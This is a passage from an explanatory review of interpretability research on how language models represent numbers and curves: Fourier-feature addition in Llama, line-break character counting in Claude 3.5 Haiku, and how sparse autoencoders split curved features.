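They conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, but they couldn't find the step where GPT-J applies the trigonometric identities. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, which also starts with circles for $a$ and $b$ and ends with a circle for $a+b$. The evidence therefore shows that the models compute with Fourier features but doesn't establish which algorithm they use. The helix for $a+b$ also had less influence on Llama's answers than on the other models'. The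 results cover only numbers encoded as a single token. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, tokenize each digit separately and need further steps to combine the digits.

### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by first computing 8 + 6 = 14, whereas the clock sum above would give 2, or February, directly. To show this, Feucht and colleagues asked the model questions about months, weekdays and hours, along with ordinary sums. For each kind of question, they trained the matrix $R$ in the patching formula to find a subspace of at most 16 dimensions that holds the starting point, the number to add or the answer.

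In the month questions, patching the last token just before the layer 18 MLP could change the starting month or the number to add, while patching it after that MLP could change the answer. The other kinds of question followed much the same pattern. But circular probes couldn't reliably detect a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Although the months form a circle at the token that names the month, layer 18 seems to combine the two inputs without using a circle.

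To find out what layer 18 produces, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between different kinds of question. When they moved the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to output February, about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they moved it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to output 14. A rotation around the months, or a memorised table that mapped directly to the month, would have produced 2. Month questions whose sums were 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September.

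The table shows the arithmetic on the circles that Llama uses, with August as 8.

| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 6 | Sum of angles | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Any even number |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, … |

On the circle with period 10, the angles add up to 504 degrees, the same angle as 144 degrees, which represents 4. The circle with period 20 separates 14 from 4, and one with period 50 separates 14 from 34. Later layers then turn 14 into February, but Feucht and colleagues haven't worked out how.

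Llama's mistakes fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68% when the sum was 13 to 24 and 31% when it was higher. If it rotated around a circle of months, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Converting the sum to a month appears to be the weak step. For "twenty months after October", Llama can compute 30 and still name the wrong month. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from questions Llama had got wrong into ordinary sums, the right total appeared in 63% of cases.

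Sometimes the patched sum was 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit for these questions because the sums are always small. The circles alone would also allow this mistake, because 100 is a multiple of every period they found, so 14 and 114 are at the same angle on every circle.

The results for weekdays are less consistent. Patching worked best when Monday counted as 5, but direct changes to the Fourier features worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The study also covers only one model and questions that move forward in time, so Llama may handle "four months before July" differently.

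Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes this adder as a mechanism that works on manifolds. These manifolds are circles of numbers. The circle of months, often cited as the standard example of a feature manifold, plays no part in the addition.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues also identified the neurons that do the adding. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs reads the activation $h$ with two vectors, $g$ and $u$, multiplies the readings, and adds a multiple of its output vector $d$ to the residual stream:

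$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\; d$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. For every neuron in layer 18, they measured what fraction of the length of $d$ lies in the answer subspace they had found for ordinary addition:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^\top d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold Feucht and colleagues chose by eye. The neurons that passed it for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one hours neuron. The table shows Llama's accuracy after the researchers changed these neurons or switched off the others in the layer's MLP. For months, weekdays and hours, the figures cover questions that go forward by at most one full cycle.

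| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 on | The 28 off | The 28 with signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

This is good evidence that the tasks share an adder, since ordinary sums alone would have been enough to identify the neurons that matter for calculations with months. Llama stays well above chance without these neurons, so they aren't the whole mechanism. The threshold may also have excluded some neurons with long periods. With only the 28 neurons active, most errors in ordinary addition occurred when both numbers were large.

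The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the Fourier plane with its own period. The neurons in the period-5 group give the sum only in combination. Their output vectors point in different directions in the plane, and when each is scaled by its neuron's activation, they add up to a vector that points roughly at the right answer.

On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly use one vector to read the starting time and the other to read the number of hours to add. They multiply the two readings, which gives the kind of product the clock identities require. But Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons compute the specific products in those identities, and on ordinary sums all 28 neurons read both numbers with both vectors.

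### Heuristics and lookup features

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, with each neuron responding to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raising the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range.

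Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama's arithmetic. They listed the types of pattern they had noticed and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped enough with one of them. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and generally by less on other problems.

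They also examined sums that Llama got wrong. On these, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than on the sums it got right. A shortage of rules wasn't the cause, because the wrong sums had more matching neurons.

The sparse method has produced a similar picture. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. They call the transcoder's units features, and they traced how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

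For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On one, a lookup feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. On the other, features respond to the rough size of the numbers and make answers in the right range more likely. If the second path narrows the answer to the nineties, only 95 fits both. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

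An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which doesn't perfectly match Claude. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. The researchers therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to check with interventions. For addition, the interventions supported the hypothesis that the paths are separate.

### Same mechanism, different errors

The accounts overlap. A lookup feature for final digits plays the same role as the circle with period 10, and the rough path plays the same role as the line and the circle with period 100. Anthropic's researchers described their features as high- and low-precision versions of Kantamneni and Tegmark's method.

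Lookup rules and rotations can be the same calculation. Suppose a network had 100 lookup features, one for each ordered pair of final digits, and each wrote the vector for the final digit of the sum. It would reach the same point on the period-10 circle as the trigonometric identities, which need only four products. One of Llama's 28 neurons fits both descriptions. One of its vectors responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. On its own, the neuron looks like a lookup rule, but its output and those of the other period-5 neurons also add up to a position on a circle.

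The combined account seems right for calendar months. The neurons look like narrow rules, but they write to shared planes, and later layers use the result as a number. If the network only had a list of separate rules, we would not expect the output of "6+8=" to work in a question about months.

Circles also don't explain some parts of the sparse account. Claude has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and these features have no natural description as waves. However, Anthropic's researchers suspect that some less important, roughly periodic features are artefacts of how a transcoder divides up a periodic representation.

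Ordinary mistakes don't help much in choosing between the accounts. If Claude's rough path is slightly off, the final digit stays correct and the answer is out by 10. We would expect the same error from circles, because the strongest alternative to the right answer is a number ten away. Nikankin and colleagues' experiment is also less decisive than it looks, because a neuron with period 2 matters most on problems of one parity. Switching it off would do the most damage to those problems, whether we call it a heuristic or part of a circle.

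The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict after damage. If the rule for 6 and 9 worked alone, removing it should spoil 36 + 59 and 16 + 79 but leave 37 + 58 intact, although that sum also ends in 5. Damaging the period-10 plane should make final digits less accurate in general. When Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test with period 2, switching off the only two parity neurons among the 28, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Because those two neurons make up the whole group, the experiment shows what the group does but not how its members combine.

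A better test would be to remove a single period-5 neuron. If that neuron is an independent rule, removing it should reduce support for the right answer on sums that match its pattern, but we couldn't predict which wrong answer would replace it. If the period-5 neurons work together by adding vectors in a plane, we can add up the remaining vectors and use the direction of their sum to predict the wrong answer before running the model.

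## How a language model counts characters to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a language model that predicts such text must also predict where each line ends. The model receives only tokens, and the input doesn't show how many characters each one contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They described the mechanism first with sparse latents and then with curves.

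In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line contains 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left, so Haiku should predict a newline. To do this, it must count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

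Gurnee and colleagues took many kinds of prose, removed the newlines, and put them back at the last word boundary that fit within a chosen width. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Ten latents and one curve

The latents came from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, so one latent can represent the same feature across those layers. This crosscoder had 10 million latents. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten that rise and fall smoothly as the line gets longer. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider towards the end of a long line. At most counts two latents are active,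 and their relative strengths show where the count lies between their peaks.

Averaging the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count gave 150 vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. The top six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The vectors form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1 and its embedding dimension is about 6. Averages of activations rebuilt from the ten latents alone followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

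A linear probe would not have revealed this structure. When trained to predict the count after layer 1, it reaches an $R^2$ of 0.985. This doesn't show that Haiku stores the count along one direction, because the probe needs only some direction along which the count rises steadily, and a curve through six dimensions can have one. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A set of 150 logistic probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of 5, so the count seems to be slightly noisy however one reads it.

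### Why the curve ripples

Haiku can represent character counts along a curve in a few dimensions, which keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. If all the counts shared a single direction, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to leave a detectable gap between neighbours. Transformers rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer processes them, which would remove most of that difference.

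Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues study a simplified version in which the counts go around in a circle. The matrix of cosines between them is then circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, as they were for the months. It takes many waves to make a narrow peak, and a five-dimensional space has room only for the constant and the two slowest pairs. If these have equal weight, the cosine between two points an angle $\theta$ apart is

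$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

| Angle between the points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 104° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between their vectors | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

The cosine falls to zero as intended, but then it drops below zero and rises again. Engineers call this ringing when it happens to a signal that has lost its high frequencies. The same effect makes the circle ripple in a three-dimensional plot. In Haiku, the average activations, the probes and the latents' directions all show ringing.

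Gurnee and colleagues also got a rippled curve from a simulation with no waves built in. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the points formed a shape like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, years and dates.

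Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal, but only relative to the pattern of similarities they chose. Since PCA tends to produce waves anyway, the ripples alone are weak evidence that Haiku needed the extra resolution. Comparing layers gives better evidence, because the peaks in the cosines get narrower and the ringing gets stronger from layer 0 to layer 3, as they should if each layer makes the count more precise.

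The directions of the count latents in Haiku are arranged in order. If they were perpendicular, there would be no ringing. So the curve in Haiku can't be fully explained by the suggestion from Peng and colleagues that latents active together can produce a curve whatever their directions. They found this for colours, with eight latents, as well as for dates.

### Adding up token lengths

The count begins with the token embeddings, which encode each token's length in characters. The average embeddings for tokens of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle and also oscillate along the third principal component.

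Attention heads in layer 0 turn these lengths into a running count. Each counting head keeps its attention on the last newline for the first $s$ tokens of a line, then spreads it over the most recent tokens, up to $r$ of them. The amount of attention left on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this to characters at an average of about 4 per token.

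One attention head, for example, attends to the newline for about the first 4 tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to 8 tokens. Tokens average about 4 characters, so while the head attends to the newline, it adds support for a count of about $4 \times 4 = 16$. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must have at least 12 tokens, and the head supports a count of about $(4 + 8) \times 4 = 48$. It also adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

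The output of each of these heads lies close to a straight line, so no single head could produce the curve, but their sum can. Suppose one head's output grows along the first axis for the first 40 characters and then stays constant, while another's grows along the second axis from 40 to 80. The sum moves along the first axis and then along the second. With more heads whose outputs grow over different ranges, the path can bend several times.

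Layer 1 heads repeat the calculation, but they can also use the estimate from layer 0. Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

### Finding the edge of the line

Haiku stores the width of each line at the newline that ends it. It seems to count this width in much the same way as it counts characters in the current line, with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how it combines the widths of several earlier lines, but it might use the longest one or a running average.

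Haiku has to compare the count $i$ at the current token with the width $k$ at the newline to determine whether the line is nearly full. If both numbers lay along a single direction, an attention head's dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. A line with 60 of its 80 characters would then score higher (4,800) than a line with 42 of 50 (2,100), although the second is much closer to its end.

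A curve makes a better comparison possible. Suppose both numbers lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. If the head rotates the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters before taking the dot product, the score is

$$\cos\big(2°\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

This is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that work this way and called them boundary heads. Each one lines up the count curve with the width curve at a small offset, so it attends most to the newline when the line is almost full.

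As in modular addition, one slow circle wouldn't be precise enough. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the toy head scores 1 when 5 characters remain and 0.995 when 8 remain. The faster waves in a rippled curve narrow the peak. But a linear map can shift only some rippled curves along themselves, and generally not the ones from the simulation. It can shift a curve made of waves, because the head only has to rotate the slowest pair of waves by some angle, the next pair by twice that angle, and so on. In Haiku, waves account for at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, so its curve is fairly close to this form.

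The toy head also gives the same score when 2 characters remain as when 8 do, because both are 3 from its peak. Similarly, one of Haiku's boundary heads produces nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku therefore uses about three heads in a layer, each with a different offset. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. Their summed outputs place the counts of remaining characters evenly along a curve that lies almost in a plane, with 92% of the variance in two components.

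After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there had to be others, because one head alone couldn't produce the curvature they saw in the total. They then found the others, so the geometric description had helped them find parts of the network they hadn't yet examined.

### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining on the line, $i$, and the length of the next token, $j$. For values from 1 to 15, the average activations for $i$ and for $j$ lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curve only moderately. On a plot of $i$ against $j$, the line $i = j$ separates the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. A single plane separates the same cases in Haiku's activations.

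Gurnee and colleagues computed this plane from the averages and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, which means that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen position where the line should break against one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word.

The sparse description of this step is just as simple. One latent activates when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a latent that promotes the word "aluminum" and one that activates near the end of the line. Other latents make a newline less likely when the word only just fits.

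Both accounts assume one likely next word. A more thorough method would take probability away from every word too long to fit and give it to the newline. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from those for the same text without newlines. It's unclear how Haiku handles words of several tokens.

### Ablation, substitution and an illusion

To test the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues set the top principal components of the count averages to zero at one early layer. This greatly increased Haiku's error when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

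The second test changed the count instead of deleting it. On the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The researchers made this substitution at three early layers and at the last two tokens, always setting the earlier token's count 6 lower so that the two counts stayed consistent. Altering only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution in the plane for characters remaining had the same effect.

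The substitution was a test on a single prompt, and it doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for 30 moves the activation along the curve and also turns some count latents down and others up.

The third test was a kind of visual illusion. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. In git diffs, which list changes to code, this string marks a place where restarting the count may make sense. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no meaning. This disrupted Haiku's prediction of the newline, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion.

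They then tried 180 two-character strings. After most of them, a newline was still the most likely prediction. The few that seriously disrupted this prediction were mostly from code, such as ">>" and "}}", and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The illusion also worked when the prompt directly asked Haiku to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. It's hard to see how anyone would have predicted the effect of "@@" without studying the counting heads, so the illusion is good evidence for them, but it isn't evidence about the shape of the curve.

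### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the sparse and geometric descriptions are dual. Apart from reconstruction error, the activations of the ten latents specify the count as fully as a position on the curve does. They see simplicity as the main difference. If a boundary head reads ten latents for the count and ten for the width, the sparse description of the head needs up to 100 connection strengths, while the geometric description needs the two curves and one offset. They call the extra burden of describing a computation in many small pieces a complexity tax.

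The geometric method has a drawback too, because someone has to know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They hadn't thought to separate the count from the line width, so they trained probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. They also assumed the count would be one-dimensional, and didn't expect Haiku to store the width only at newlines.

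The researchers used the latents to find where to look, but this took time. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the passages that activated them didn't reveal how they differed. The researchers found the differences by testing the latents on synthetic text. Once they knew that the variable was the character count, they could label every token with its count, average the activations for each count and plot the curve. This is much harder for a concept with no obvious scale. For the more semantic steps, they relied on latents alone.

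They ask for methods to find such curves automatically. Bhalla and colleagues have since built one that groups latents by whether they fire together or suppress one another. In an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered the curves the team already knew about and found new ones.

The way the ten latents divide the curve may also be less arbitrary than it seems. Crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues tentatively attribute to the start of the line acting as a fixed point. But they did see some splitting, with three latents all covering roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the edge.

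### Replications in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a partial replication on 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. GPT-2 models placed 12–20% of newlines correctly, compared with 60–78% for the larger Pythia and Qwen3 models and all the Gemma models. Pythia-410m scored 64% while the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 20%, so size doesn't explain the gap. T-Tech suspects that differences in training data caused it.

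The table shows the layer where a linear probe best predicted the count, and the share of variance among that layer's average activations that the first three principal components captured.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
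| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Most of the models have smooth, ordered curves like Haiku's, and the SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 contain latents that peak at particular counts. But the best layer is never one of the first two. A readable count doesn't guarantee good line breaks. The probe does slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-160m places only 36% of newlines correctly.

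T-Tech used a single line width, so the character count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150. A probe for one is therefore also a probe for the other, and some of the later peaks may reflect the number remaining. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. T-Tech also ran no interventions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and plotted Gemma 3 4B's average activations for each character count at different depths. In early layers the counts lie almost on a line, with the higher counts bunched together. They form a smooth spiral only at about layers 18 to 22 of 34, and the spiral loses its simple form by layer 26. Yet the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, perhaps partly because damage to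 early layers can spread to every later layer. Even so, a smooth spiral is not a reliable guide to where a model does its counting.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoder latents with single neurons. Of the eight cleanest count latents at layer 20, seven rise and fall with the count much as a single neuron does. This partly supports the sparse description, since these latents correspond to parts of the network and aren't just a convenient way to divide up a curve. However, a looser search across all layers found 142 latents with a peak, of which only 27 closely matched a neuron.

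Two studies connect the curve more directly to performance. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its count averages closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its newline predictions. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying the improved representation into the original model didn't reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something else that contributed to it.

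### Brackets, tables and magnitudes

Haiku represents the row and column numbers of tables on similar curves, with the same ringing and baseball-seam shape. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether ordered quantities in general look like this, using four tasks in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

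| Variable | Values | Components needed | Linear probe on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Indentation of code | 0–5 | 2–3 (1 in some Qwen layers) | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

The number of components measures the embedding dimension. Haiku's curve needs six components to reach 95% of the variance, whereas values lie close to a straight line if one component captures over 90%. The first two rows therefore only weakly support Bassi and Tomar's interpretation of them as replications of Haiku's curve. The bracket result is weaker still, because in Gemma 2 2B depth 0 has its own direction and depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. The single component may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets".

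Orders of magnitude, in the last row, give the clearest negative result. They show no clear ordering in the PCA plot, although a linear probe can partly recover them. Between 6 and 12 of the 20 most relevant SAE latents respond selectively to certain magnitudes, but their activations rise and fall erratically from one magnitude to the next. This seems to conflict with the number helix in models that add. However, Bassi and Tomar used numbers from ordinary web text, where a number might be a price, a year or part of an address, and the model may not need to work out its size.

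One proposal is that clean curves form when a single token determines the value, and that variables which depend on several positions have messier representations. Haiku's character count is hard to reconcile with this, because it depends on every token since the last newline. Bracket depth doesn't fit well either, because a bracket's depth depends on all the brackets before it.

Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that twist these representations, by measuring how much each head changes the distances between values. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. But a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so this score could be low even for a boundary head like Haiku's. Replacing the top three components with those of a token that had a different value made the linear probes much less accurate, while replacing random directions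 usually made almost no difference. They didn't test whether the models' own predictions changed.

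## What sparse autoencoders recover from curved features

Haiku represents its character count along one curve, which the crosscoder split among ten latents. Bhalla and colleagues asked whether SAEs usually split curved features this way. An SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their geometry, so they studied how that geometry is divided among the latents and whether it can be identified from them.

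### Capture, shattering and dilution

They describe three possible outcomes. In compact capture, a small, fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold. If the manifold has embedding dimension $k$, there is a set $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every point $x$ on the manifold. Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $z_i(x)$ is its score, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The latents in $S$ work like coordinate axes, and their scores give the position on the manifold.

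In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. The latents therefore overlap heavily, but no small group can represent the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. For a loop of months, the outcomes would look like this.

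| Outcome | Latents for the loop | Active in June | How the latents fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the embedding dimension | All of them | Together |
| Shattering | Many | One or two | One excludes another |
| Dilution | Many | Several, some shared with May and July | Some together, some apart |

The SAE's loss can be lower with tiling even when a few shared latents would reconstruct the manifold exactly. On a flat circle of months, twelve tiles need one fewer active latent at most points than four latents along two axes, but they leave a squared error of 0.023. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, tiling gives the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.023. With 58 tiles, that threshold falls to 0.001, so a weaker sparsity penalty is enough to make an SAE tile when it has more latents to spare.

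### The condition for capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, a measure called coherence. Suppose that the manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, that some $k$ directions in the dictionary span exactly this subspace, and that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a small error, an idealised decoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error of the same order. The proof relies on older results about sparse recovery. If a direction outside the group is too similar to those inside it, a combination that includes that direction could reconstruct a point about as well as the correct combination.

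For a flat circle, $k$ is 2 and the limit on $\mu$ is 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be at least about 70 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, the limit is 1/11, or about 85 degrees. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.09, which is already at that limit, and trained dictionaries are usually less evenly spread than random ones.

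The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right $k$ directions, and gives no reason to expect that training will find them. A dictionary that tiles a circle with twelve directions at 30-degree intervals breaks the theorem's condition, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87. The theorem's idealised decoder picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts it, and repeats, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all its scores in one step.

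Standard SAEs have a further problem with circles because their scores can't be negative. Four latents along two axes can cover a flat circle, but they include opposite directions, which have an absolute cosine of 1. The most spread-out alternative is three latents 120 degrees apart, with an absolute cosine of 0.5. Both values exceed 1/3, so a standard SAE can't cover this circle while satisfying the theorem's condition.

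### Forty-eight known shapes

To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (a sheet rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 in all, rescaled them to the same typical size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

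Because they knew what each shape had contributed, they could test directly whether the SAE had captured it. For each shape, they chose the few latents whose directions best explained its contribution, discarded the scores of all the others, and measured how much of the contribution's variance the chosen latents reproduced. The SAE has captured a circle, for example, if two latents are enough to reproduce it.

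Sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and with more, several redundant latents fired at each point, an effect called dilution. Even the best setting could not capture the shapes completely. Their average embedding dimension is about 2.6, so four shapes need 10 or 11 coordinates, more than four active latents can supply.

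The test was also easy in one respect, because the 48 subspaces need 126 dimensions in total and could just fit in the 128-dimensional space without overlapping, although random placement made them overlap. A language model probably has far more features than could fit without overlap.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of this work, describes dilution as halfway between shattering and capture. That fits how much the latents share, but it could mislead someone choosing how many active latents to allow, because in the artificial data dilution appeared when an SAE had more active latents than it needed for capture.

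### Layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found the curves for temperatures, years and colours. They used five designs, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most allowed 64, 128 or 256 of them to be active. The researchers trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of general text and analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

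No small group of latents was enough to reconstruct a manifold. On average across manifolds and SAE designs, the explained variance kept rising as more latents contributed, and levelled off only well past the manifold's embedding dimension. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute curved features. Individual latents reconstruct local patches, which together cover the shape.

This test is less conclusive than the artificial one because nobody knows what a manifold contributes to Llama's activations. Some of the extra latents may be reconstructing other things that differ between the prompts. For example, most of the SAEs learned some latents for years that fire every ten years, on one final digit, and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count both as fragments of the curve of years. But ten latents for final digits and ten for decades are enough to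 identify any year in a century, and the digit latents might be useful for other numbers too, so someone who believes in atomic features could say the SAE had found the parts that make up the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another and found that their latents pointed in different directions and fired on different inputs, but that the SAEs' coordinates for points along the same manifold agreed closely. If SAEs can divide the same manifold in many equally good ways, that would explain some of the disagreement between random seeds. The atomic theory also predicts disagreement among the less common features.

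### Grouping latents by when they fire

If an SAE scatters a manifold over many latents, someone has to put them back together without knowing what the manifold is. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. They record only whether each latent is active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$), and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

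The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after adjusting for all the other latents. The adjustment removes indirect links. For example, if latents for "June" and "rent" fire together only because both often fire with a latent for dates, their coupling should be near zero.

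The couplings are mostly positive in capture, mostly negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution. The researchers therefore look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign. They keep a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its scores.

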